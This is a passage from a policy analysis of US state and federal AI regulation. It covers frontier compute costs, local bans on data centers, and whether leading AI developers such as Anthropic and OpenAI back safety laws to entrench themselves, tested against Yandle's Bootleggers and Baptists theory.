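If one version of a product satisfies every state, the company avoids most of the repeated cost. Richardson and Tanenblatt give the example of a hiring tool that must meet California's rules on bias testing and record-keeping, Colorado's impact assessments, and New York City's independent bias audit. Colorado repealed the impact assessment requirement less than four months after they wrote this. California requires employers to keep records for four years and Colorado for three, so keeping them for four years satisfies both. The New York City audit is still an extra expense, because keeping records for other jurisdictions doesn't replace it.

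Following the strictest state's rules nationwide is also more practical for paperwork requirements than for rules that change the product. Brennen finds that Republican-backed chatbot laws are more likely to require strong age verification and parental oversight. An app that checked everyone's age nationwide would lose adult users in states that don't require the checks. A large company can build a separate version for each state, but a small one may have to either use the strict version everywhere or leave some states, as Bluesky left Mississippi.

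Frontier developers have a much easier time complying, because Illinois and New York largely copied California's thresholds and definitions. KPMG (2026) suggests that the three laws could amount to a national standard in practice, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier companies to follow the strictest common standard. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI had opposed earlier bills of this kind but endorsed the Illinois one. OpenAI described the process as a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few large states set the rule and the rest of the market follows. CSIS notes that bills in Michigan and Massachusetts take a similar approach, though Connecticut has so far enacted only the whistleblower protections.

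This convergence answers the complaint about cost, but not the democratic objection that Frazier and Thierer raise in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*. They object that legislators in California, Colorado, Illinois and New York are imposing their will on the rest of the country. They have a point, since a voter in Ohio had no say in California's SB 53. They favour action by Congress, where that voter would at least have a representative.

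The frontier laws thus vary the least from state to state, and they exempt smaller developers from their most expensive requirements. Rules on AI products and the use of AI vary more and often have no such exemption. If the patchwork entrenches anyone, it will do so in the market for AI products.

### Preemption so far

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Republican senators tried it in 2025 by adding a moratorium on state AI laws to a budget bill, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Whittaker, in *Tech Policy 2026 Look Ahead*, calls preemption the Republican Party's biggest internal divide on technology, because many Republican states have their own laws to defend.

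President Trump then turned to an executive order in December 2025, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws that were not "minimally burdensome". It also told the Commerce Department to look into withholding federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. An order can't repeal a state law, so the task force has to win in court. According to a newsletter on JD Supra, it will probably argue that a state law interferes with interstate commerce or that existing federal law already overrides it. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt at preemption since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026).

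The threat to broadband money doesn't seem to have worked very well. Counting California, the states that had passed AI laws by July 2026 had more of this money at stake on average ($874 million) than the states that had passed none ($780 million). Brennen thinks the order may have changed what states legislate about, because it included a promise to leave child safety and data centers alone, and both became popular subjects in 2026. Both would have drawn attention anyway, but if he is right, the order backfired for start-ups by steering legislators away from frontier laws, which exempt small developers, and towards chatbot laws, which often don't.

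The Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June 2026, would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). In exchange, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), although one of its two authors, Lori Trahan, is a House Democrat. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

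Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take over in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard has become possible. Leicht, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, had argued that the best time to pass legislation would be after the midterms and before the next primaries begin. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Before the elections, the Institute for Law & AI judged that one earlier push would most likely produce no law, and that still seems a reasonable prediction for 2027.

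### Would one federal rule help small firms?

Who benefits from a federal rule depends on which state laws it replaces. The June draft covers laws on AI development. If courts read that phrase narrowly, the draft would suspend the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois but leave Colorado's hiring rules and the chatbot laws in place. OpenAI and Google would then have to write one set of reports instead of three, while a start-up with a hiring tool or a companion app would still have to follow all the same state laws as before.

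A federal rule on products could do more for start-ups, but only if it stopped states from adding to it. If it were a minimum, California could keep its stricter law and the patchwork would remain. Suppose five states have laws, each law costs $50,000 to follow, and half the work done for the first state carries over to each of the others. A start-up selling in all five spends $150,000. A single federal rule that cost $50,000 to follow would save it $100,000. But a small firm that operates only in a state with no AI law would go from paying nothing to paying $50,000, and there are many more local firms than national start-ups.

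Congress could also override state laws without replacing them. Small firms would gain the most relative to their revenue, including those that had been using a biased hiring tool or a harmful chatbot.

States can reduce the repetition without waiting for Congress by accepting one another's paperwork. Colorado already does something like this with federal law. A lender that sends the notice federal credit rules require doesn't have to send a second one under the state's AI law. If Illinois accepted a risk assessment written for California, the start-up would save much of the cost of complying in a second state, and Illinois could keep its own penalties and enforcement. Wu and Liu suggest a commercial version, in which specialist firms handle compliance for many start-ups and spread the cost among them.

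A single national rule would not necessarily help small firms. If it required approval before sale, as American drug law does, it could harm start-ups more than a few extra notices in each state would.

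## Do compute costs concentrate frontier AI more than regulation does?

Frontier developers spend far more on computing power than on complying with current safety laws. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $110 million a day, according to Josh You (2026) in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The highest estimate for a year of safety reports under the Commerce Department's proposed rule is $815,500, which is about what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure every 11 minutes.

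### What a frontier model costs

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, cost $490 million. The training took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, so the estimate is about $2 per chip-hour.

Nobody seems to have published the training cost of a model from late 2026, but growth rates give a rough range. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues found in 2024 that the cost of a frontier training run had risen 2.4 times a year since 2016. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the current rate at 3.5 times a year. Applying these rates to Grok 4's cost gives $1.7 billion and $2.9 billion for December 2026. The figure could also be lower. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* finds that the cost of the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database has risen only tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, which would imply about $1.3 billion. But the database lacks cost estimates for many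 models, perhaps including the newest ones. A round guess of $2 billion seems reasonable.

The final training run is also a small part of the cost. Before it, a company pays for experiments, generating training data, and models it never releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies.

| Company and period | Computing for research and development | Share spent on final training runs |
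|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

At OpenAI's 2024 ratio of research computing to training-run spending, a company planning a $2 billion run would need about $20 billion for research computing. The leading developers can pay that. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October and still held $131 billion.

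Revenue is concentrated too. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much as those two, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

Investment in computing is spread a little more widely. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the biggest cloud and data-center companies will invest $770 billion of capital in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic together spend about $90 billion a year on computing, roughly an eighth as much, though renting chips isn't quite the same as building data centers. Epoch AI also finds that most of the world's AI computing probably doesn't go to frontier developers. A well-funded challenger could therefore, in principle, rent enough chips, but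 it would have to outbid other customers because demand still exceeds supply, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

### Other barriers to entry

One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Large developers reserve capacity years ahead. Anthropic has about $895 billion in commitments, nearly all for computing, according to its stock-market filing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The filing also states that computing rented at short notice costs significantly more than computing under multi-year contracts. Newcomers can't easily get these cheaper contracts, because suppliers want to know that a customer will still exist in five years.

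A data center that draws one gigawatt costs about $38 billion up front and takes about two years to build. If training costs keep growing 3.5-fold each year, they will be about 14 times higher by the time a challenger that starts building now can turn on its chips.

Skilled researchers are expensive. Cottier and colleagues estimated that staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing the frontier models they examined. Data seems to be a lower barrier, because developers can generate much of it with existing models or copy it from a competitor's model.

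It is less clear how hard it is for customers to leave. In *Anthropic*, a report for investors, Rolfes (2026) argues that switching costs outlast any lead on benchmarks. Businesses that were Anthropic customers a year ago now spend about nine times as much with it, but that could be because they like the product rather than because they are stuck with it. Mowshowitz links the company's slower growth in the third quarter to a period when its models were weaker and OpenAI had a strong one. If that is right, many customers can switch quite quickly.

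### When would compliance costs matter?

The table shows the $815,500 estimate, and 10 and 100 times that amount, as shares of a developer's spending on computing. The estimate leaves out testing and security.

| Yearly compliance cost | $100 million training run | $1 billion run | $2 billion run | Anthropic's yearly computing ($40 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $815,500 | 0.8% | 0.08% | 0.04% | 0.002% |
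| $8.2 million | 8% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.02% |
| $82 million | 82% | 8% | 4% | 0.2% |

Even for the $100 million run, the original estimate adds only as much as frontier training costs rise in two or three days. Ten times the estimate adds as much as they rise in about three weeks. A hundred times the estimate nearly doubles the cost of the $100 million run, which would surely put off some investors. But a run that size is far from the frontier, and it would probably fall below the 10^26 FLOPs at which the American state laws start to apply.

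A better test is a company that might one day reach the frontier. Z.ai's yearly research computing cost $216 million, so it could have absorbed compliance costs of $8.2 million (4% of that) but would have struggled with $82 million (38%). A newcomer would spend nearly that much, $80 million, if it had to hire 100 safety and security specialists at $800,000 each. California's SB 53 doesn't require anything like this, but a stricter law could.

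The comparison works for reports and audits but not for a rule that can delay a model's release, since a few weeks' delay could easily cost more than any compliance programme in the table.

High computing costs alone don't explain why there are so few frontier developers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue has lately grown faster than the cost of training, which in the free-entry model should allow more competitors. But developers choose how much to spend on computing, and they spend more as they earn more, because a better model wins customers. If this keeps frontier AI concentrated however large the market grows, abolishing every safety law would add few developers.

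### Was the frontier already concentrated?

SB 53, the first American frontier AI law, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). By late 2025, Epoch AI already counted only five companies at the frontier of computing: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. By then, Character.AI had already stopped training large models because of the expense, and OpenAI had spent $5 billion on research computing in 2024.

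Frontier laws therefore can't have caused the original concentration. Even if companies expected such laws because California debated SB 1047 in 2024, complying with that bill would have cost far less than the computing a challenger needed.

Laws that came after five companies had pulled ahead could still help keep the frontier concentrated by stopping a sixth from joining them. Less than a year of evidence is too little to judge whether they will, but the order among the five is still changing. Anthropic had much less computing power than OpenAI in 2025, but more revenue by mid-2026.

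### How closely others can follow

How far a developer trails the frontier depends on more than its spending on computing. Z.ai spent about a twentieth as much on research computing as OpenAI had. On tests of hacking ability, its GLM-5.3 matched in October 2026 the level the best closed models had reached six or seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The gap between open-weight and closed models is shorter on Epoch AI's general index, at about four months.

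One reason is distillation, or training a model on a stronger one's answers. Anthropic accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models for this purpose. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, because they can learn from the leaders, and so to spend a larger share of their computing on final training runs. MiniMax fits that pattern but Z.ai doesn't, and without its video models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%, close to the other two. So the evidence that followers save money by skipping experiments is weak. A company that depends on copying the leader will also find it hard to get ahead.

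American and European companies publish open weights too. The French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, The Next Web reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). On December 1 Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model. It passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Amazon is an established company, but a start-up can still build on its model.

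Falling prices also help followers and their customers. Roodman (2026) finds in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of reaching a given level of performance on five benchmarks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. A fixed level of ability therefore becomes cheap very quickly, while the newest level keeps getting more expensive to create. As a result, a company with a steady budget can expect to match last year's best model but never the current one.

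These forces greatly increase competition in products and in models behind the frontier. They increase it less at the frontier, where customers seem willing to pay a large premium for a lead of a few months. China's six leading AI firms are close behind the frontier developers in ability but earn far less revenue, which leaves them less money for the next generation of models.

### Limits on data centers

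Some regulation driven by public backlash targets computing power directly. On November 3, 2026, local voters in 10 states decided 41 measures on data centers, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). All but one went against data centers, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Five of its towns, including Piqua and Urbana, banned data centers outright, and four others banned those using more than 25 megawatts. Illinois had seven measures, some of them only advisory, and some communities there backed a moratorium on large data centers.

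Public anger drove these votes, though not all of it was about AI. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) attributes the results to utility costs and pollution. *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (Brookings, 2026) describes the local disputes as a proxy for wider worries about AI's effect on jobs and daily life.

Opponents had stopped or delayed many projects before the elections. Spotlight PA (2026) reports that at least 75 projects worth roughly $130 billion stalled or failed in the first three months of 2026. But developers had probably proposed some of these without a customer or a realistic plan, so less actual capacity was lost than those figures suggest.

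A 25-megawatt limit mainly affects big projects. A data center of that size costs about $950 million, at $38 billion per gigawatt, and has plenty of capacity for a small cloud company. It would need about 17 months to use as much electricity as Grok 4's training did (310 gigawatt-hours). In theory, the limit therefore restricts frontier developers and spares smaller ones.

### Who gains when sites are scarce?

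Scarcity can still help a large developer if it raises a newcomer's costs more than the developer's. About half of Anthropic's computing bill in the third quarter was for capacity rented at short notice. If bans on new data centers raised short-term prices by 30% without affecting existing contracts, Anthropic's bill would rise by about 15%, while a newcomer renting everything at short notice would pay 30% more. Salop and Scheffman describe this kind of gap, although Anthropic would profit only if it could pass enough of its own increase on to customers.

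If limits on data centers caused a shortage of computing power, companies that own data centers would do better than those that rent. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google and SpaceXAI, among others, and has committed about $121 billion to Google alone (Williams 2026, *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*). Google and SpaceXAI train frontier models themselves, so in a shortage they could charge competitors like Anthropic more or keep the chips for their own use. The limits could therefore shift the advantage from leading developers that rent to leading developers that own.

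On the other hand, the companies with the largest building plans have the most to lose from a ban on data center construction. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to hold the equivalent of 3.7 million H100 chips by January 2028, more than twice as many as in the largest data center known today. If a ban stopped a project like that, Meta would lose far more computing power than any start-up would, and developers that need less would find it easier to keep up.

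The advantage of existing capacity also fades quickly if construction continues. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5 times a year. At that rate, chips sold in the latest 12 months make up about 60% of all the computing power sold so far. Stopping construction everywhere would preserve today's shares of computing power for years, but a few dozen local bans won't, because a developer can build in another county or in a state that wants the tax revenue.

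The effect would be much larger if whole states acted. In an October poll that Trapnell cites, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centers. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that the incoming governor of Texas, Gina Hinojosa, called during the campaign for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. Chinese developers would gain from statewide bans because they could keep building at home.

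In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2026) support communities that resist data centers, but doubt that this resistance hurts the biggest AI companies much. They argue that campaigns tend to succeed against speculative, early-stage projects and fail against well-funded ones. In Saline Township, Michigan, for example, officials voted to reject a data center backed by OpenAI and Oracle, but the developers sued the town of 3,000 people and won a settlement that let them build. If this pattern holds, local opposition works like a fixed cost. A lawsuit costs about the same whether a company plans one data center or fifty, and only richer companies can afford to keep suing.

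They also argue that the fight distracts people from the wealth and political influence the companies have already accumulated, and that the companies may be counting on this distraction. They offer no evidence that the companies are, and voters can care about electricity bills and corporate power at the same time. But the costs support their main point. A company that spends $40 billion a year on computing can absorb the loss of several sites, and it keeps its cash and customers if the next one is blocked.

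Schneier and Sanders would prefer to tax AI computation, among other measures. The tax would grow with use, so unlike a lawsuit or an audit, it wouldn't favor large companies simply for being large. It would still make catching up more expensive, because a challenger has to train its first models before it has any revenue to pay the tax with.

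## Are the largest developers behind the laws that regulate them?

Critics suspect the leading AI developers of using their influence to get safety laws that hurt smaller competitors. A company that spends tens of billions of dollars a year on computing can afford to lobby. The suspicion rests on a well-known economic theory, and it can be partly tested against the record of who supported which bill.

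### Bootleggers and Baptists

In his 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists*, Yandle explains how he arrived at the theory. He joined a federal council in 1976 to review proposed regulations, expecting to teach regulators some economics, but many of them already knew it. He was more surprised to find that companies didn't always oppose costly rules, and sometimes worried that he would get rid of them.

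He concluded that regulators were trying to limit trouble for themselves, such as the consequences of making a mistake or annoying a legislator. They favored simple, uniform rules because these are easy to enforce. Industry wanted protection from competition and technological change, which a carefully written rule could provide while appearing to serve only the public.

The "Bootleggers and Baptists" theory is named after two groups that supported laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because their legal competitors had to close for the day. For a safety law to fit the theory, a company must support it and profit from it, the law must burden that company's rivals more, and moral campaigners must supply the public justification.

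In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, a 1999 follow-up, Yandle adds that bootleggers care more about a rule's details than its principle. They want bars closed on Sundays but would never support a ban on Sunday drinking. He lists signs of their influence, including stricter standards for new plants than for old ones, exemptions for products already on sale, and requirements to use a particular technology. In 1977, for example, Congress required every new coal-fired power plant to install scrubbers, which clean the exhaust, even if the plant burned clean coal. Eastern producers of dirty coal celebrated because cleaner western coal had lost much of its advantage.

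The Baptists in such a coalition believe what they say, and a company can believe it too and still profit. Yandle describes how restrictions to protect the northern spotted owl closed more than 5 million acres of federal forest to logging in the early 1990s. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had to limit logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, but timber prices soared and its quarterly earnings rose 81%. Weyerhaeuser employed biologists to look for owls on other people's land, but it would have gained from the restrictions even if it had done nothing.

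The theory is too easy to apply. Almost every law benefits some company, and Yandle remarks that once people know the theory, they see bootleggers and Baptists everywhere. A fair test also has to count the companies that stood to gain from a law but fought it anyway.

### Who supported which bill?

The table covers California's failed SB 1047 and the three state frontier laws that passed.

| | SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) |
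|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sought changes, then said benefits probably outweighed costs | Endorsed | Criticised a draft, supported the final deal | Endorsed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked for other ways to comply | Supported the final deal | Endorsed |
| Google | Opposed | Trade groups opposed | Trade groups opposed | Trade groups opposed |
| Meta | Opposed | Lobbied against | Trade groups opposed | Trade groups opposed |
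| Venture investors and start-up groups | Mostly opposed | Critical | Mostly opposed | Andreessen Horowitz's trade group opposed |
| AI safety groups | Sponsored | Sponsored or supported | Supported | Supported |

A trade group's letter doesn't prove that every member agrees with it, so those entries are weaker evidence than a company's own statement. Even so, most of the largest companies fought most of these bills. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* says that large parts of the industry pushed against SB 1047 "with all their might", although the bill covered a narrow class of models. Elon Musk was an exception and supported the bill, which would have covered his own AI company.

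The industry was more evenly split over Illinois's SB 315. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill, while the trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and Chamber of Progress opposed it, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work*. The opponents argued that mandatory audits were premature because nobody had certified any auditors or agreed on a method. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* lists Google, Apple, Amazon and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz among Chamber of Progress's partners.

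The entrenchment theory does not easily explain Google's position. Its parent company had about $400 billion in revenue in 2025, so a $10 million safety programme would cost it 0.0025% of revenue, compared with 0.02% for a developer with $50 billion in revenue. If fixed compliance costs protected the biggest firms, Google should have supported the law most strongly. The support came instead from two younger companies, for which the programme would take a larger share of revenue.

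Anthropic could still gain from SB 315, but mainly over other large developers. The law reaches perhaps a dozen companies and exempts start-ups, according to the law firm Akerman. Anthropic's head of state government relations told WIRED that the law would help set "a baseline that every leading AI developer is expected to meet". Anthropic was already doing much of what the law requires, while a competitor that had spent less on safety, which might be Meta or Musk's company, would have to catch up. This would raise rivals' costs in the sense that Salop and Scheffman describe, though these rivals are among the richest companies in the world.

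Yandle's signs are also mostly missing from the frontier laws. The laws don't exempt existing developers' future models or prescribe any company's technology. They place the heaviest duties on established companies and lighter ones on newcomers. California's chatbot law for children comes closer to his description, because from 2032 new chatbots will need an audit before launch that existing ones never needed.

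### What companies changed in the bills

Since bootleggers care most about details, the amendments that companies asked for may reveal more than their endorsements. In Illinois, one set of amendments combined requests from Anthropic, the safety group Secure AI, the state's emergency agency and Senate Republicans. According to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, the changes moved a deadline from 2027 to 2028, required large developers to file disclosure statements and pay fees, and clarified that the bill created no civil liability. They also added requirements to the safety framework.

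It isn't clear who asked for which change. The later deadline and the liability clause help every company the law covers, including Anthropic. The fees and disclosures apply only to large developers. None of these changes makes things harder for start-ups, so if Anthropic used its influence for its own benefit, it did so by making the law less burdensome.

The same was true in New York, where legislators had passed an audit requirement that was dropped during months of negotiation. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, industry had heavy influence in those negotiations. Anthropic's Jack Clark had complained that the multimillion-dollar fines in an earlier draft could endanger smaller companies. His complaint suggests that Anthropic didn't want the law to hurt those companies, though it was also a convenient argument for lower fines.

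OpenAI's change of position is fairly easy to explain, because by 2026 it already had to comply with California's nearly identical law, and endorsing the Illinois one committed it to little beyond the audit. The endorsement also gave the company a model to offer Congress and other states instead of something stricter.

### Money in the 2026 elections

Leading the Future, the largest political fund in the dispute, has worked against state regulation. It is a super PAC (a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) that began in August 2025 with backing from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Joe Lonsdale, a venture investor and co-founder of the software company Palantir, also gave money. The group said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. By early 2026, Meta had set aside about $65 million for its own groups, which focused on state races.

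Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Public First and its allies hoped to raise at least $50 million. The companies and investors resisting state rules began the election year with almost four times that amount.

Anthropic's donation fits Yandle's theory better than anything else on record. He expected bootleggers to pay for the politics while Baptists made the moral case, and Anthropic, which might profit from safety rules, funded people who campaign for them. But he also expected bootleggers to hide their involvement, and Anthropic made its donation public. The theory also doesn't easily explain the much larger sums from companies that opposed the rules.

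Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Some of the group's advertisements attacked his past job at Palantir and that company's work for immigration enforcement, but didn't mention his AI bill. Polls suggest that voters like AI regulation, which may explain the omission. Advertisements like these let the industry fight a popular law without defending an unpopular position.

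OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a group that campaigns against state AI laws, while the company endorsed one of those laws. Brockman gave the money personally, so the two acts may not be part of a single strategy. If they are, that strategy would benefit OpenAI whether or not the states keep legislating.

### Why ask Congress to override the states?

In March 2025 OpenAI and Google each asked the White House to support federal preemption of state AI laws. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz have also pressed for a national rule. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposed the ten-year moratorium on state laws that Congress considered that spring, calling it too blunt.

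A company that expected state laws to protect it from competition would have no reason to ask Congress to remove them, so the requests count against the idea that these companies wanted the laws. But a company might dislike 50 state laws and still want one federal law that suits it, so the requests don't count against every version of the charge of regulatory capture.

Yandle saw this pattern in environmental policy. Industries with national markets preferred a single federal statute to lawsuits under the common law, the rules that judges build up case by case. Judges were unpredictable and sometimes shut polluters down, and an industry couldn't organise a cartel around their decisions. Environmental groups also preferred federal statutes, because lobbying Congress was easier than lobbying 50 state capitals.

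The answer therefore depends on what would replace the state laws. A moratorium with no federal standard would free every developer from its duties under those laws, and it would save the largest developers the most money because they have the most duties. A federal licence would be much closer to what Yandle described. The requests of 2025 leaned towards a moratorium with no federal standard.

When Governor Pritzker signed SB 315, he said Congress and the president had not passed a similar law because many of them were "captive to special interests" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). He was promoting his own law, but the lobbying and campaign money make his claim that special interests block regulation at least as plausible as the usual claim that the largest developers are behind it.

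### The charge against Anthropic and OpenAI

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote in October 2025 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he said was damaging start-ups. Advocates of open-weight models had already made similar charges against more companies. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would leave a few companies in control of AI.

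The R Street Institute applies Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" theory to the charge that the largest developers are behind AI laws, casting AI safety advocates as the Baptists. On this view, the advocates' fears are sincere, and the leading developers benefit from them.

The critics' best evidence is Sam Altman's testimony to a Senate committee in May 2023, when he said a new agency should license AI systems above a certain level of capability. Licensing kept new long-distance airlines out of the American market for 40 years. But Altman also said the rules shouldn't burden small companies, and OpenAI later opposed SB 1047, which didn't require a licence. If OpenAI had planned to entrench itself through regulation, it would probably have supported the bill.

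Amodei answered Sacks in a public statement the same month. He wrote that Anthropic had supported SB 53's exemption for companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among its most important customers. The point about customers is convincing for start-ups that build products on Anthropic's models, but it doesn't cover start-ups that train competing models, whose disappearance would entrench Anthropic at the frontier.

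The text of Anthropic's June 2026 proposal supports Amodei on the main point and doesn't match Sacks's claim that such rules target small companies. Its financial thresholds exempt nearly all start-ups, and Anthropic itself would have to undergo the tests and pay for them. Andreessen Horowitz made a more careful criticism of SB 53 after it passed. Its head of government affairs credited the law with some thoughtful provisions for start-ups, but warned that regulating how companies develop AI could still entrench the biggest ones.

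That warning applies better to the power to block models, which Anthropic's proposal includes and SB 53 does not. Open-weight developers have particular reason to worry about this power. A company that sells access to a closed model can repair a faulty safeguard after release, but a developer can't recall weights it has published, so officials might reasonably demand more evidence before an open release. If they often refused such releases, Anthropic and OpenAI would lose some of their cheapest competitors, even if safety justified the refusals.

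The people who accuse large developers of regulatory capture have interests too. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, questions the sincerity of some corporate accusations of capture that seem to serve the accusers, and cites LeCun and Andreessen Horowitz as examples. SB 1047 could have covered larger open-weight models that Meta trained later, and venture investors own shares in companies that hope to grow past the thresholds. These interests are a reason to check the accusers' claims, as with Anthropic's, but they don't prove the claims false.

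Motive and effect need separate evidence. Suppose Anthropic's leaders sincerely fear a catastrophe and persuade Congress to require a six-month review of every new frontier model. A challenger with five months of cash would fail, however sincere those leaders were. If they instead supported SB 315 in the hope of crushing start-ups, the law would not do so, because it exempts them. A company can even benefit from a law it opposed, as Reynolds did with the tobacco law. Internal emails could settle what a company's motive was, but judging a law's effect requires knowing whom it covers, what it costs them, and who stays out of the market as a result.

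### Do researchers find capture?

Wei and colleagues interviewed experts on AI policy in January and February 2024, in 17 sessions of 40 to 60 minutes. The experts included current and former congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, but nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The researchers counted a case as capture only if industry influence produced a policy that went against the public interest. Lobbying alone didn't qualify, and neither did a bad policy that industry hadn't influenced.

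Most of the experts feared capture would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted it was happening. One said regulatory barriers to entry mattered little compared with "billion-dollar training runs". The other said AI developers weren't yet seeking such barriers because they hadn't turned their products into a successful business.

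The second reason no longer holds, because OpenAI and Anthropic now have enormous revenue to protect. The interviews also took place before any state had passed a frontier law, and 17 sessions with a hand-picked group can't show how common a practice is. The interviews are more useful for explaining how influence works. In 15 of the 17, experts mentioned agenda-setting, such as persuading officials that regulation would make America lose its lead over China. In 13, they mentioned direct advocacy, including private meetings and dinners. Wei and colleagues add that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

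One former congressional staffer described something close to raising rivals' costs, suggesting that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law so that they avoid new spending while competitors have to match them. SB 53 helps large companies avoid new spending because each developer writes its own framework. It puts less pressure on competitors to match them, since a competitor can write a weaker framework.

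Smaller companies also lobby. Two of the experts independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister who became involved with the start-up Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption from the EU's AI Act that would have covered the company. Smaller companies' lobbying can be as self-interested as that of the largest developers, though an exemption for Mistral would have made the market less concentrated.

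In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying to retaliation against whistleblowers, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The two arguments that most often accompanied these mechanisms were both for fewer rules. The argument that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16% of the articles, and the argument that it amounts to red tape appeared in 15%.

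Birhane and colleagues state that their study doesn't measure how much capture occurs, and the way they selected and labelled articles confirms this. Twenty-five of the 100 articles came from a collection that researchers had compiled on regulation and capture. Lobbying appeared in 40% of those but in only 3% of the other 75, which came from Reuters. Two people labelled each article. At first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100, and they settled the rest by discussion.

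The list of mechanisms also makes some forms of capture easier to find than others. It includes breaking copyright law, which many people would call lawbreaking rather than capture. None of the 27 mechanisms specifically describes a company asking for a rule that would burden its competitors, so such a request would fall under a broader heading such as lobbying. The study is therefore decent evidence that companies often argue against regulation in public, but weaker evidence that they rarely seek rules to keep others out.

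Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies can weaken regulation in a subtler way, by using safety research to head off binding law. A company can present its tests as rigorous enough for the public to trust its voluntary promises, but too new for legislators to write into law. In its response to SB 1047, for example, Anthropic called the immaturity of AI testing a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

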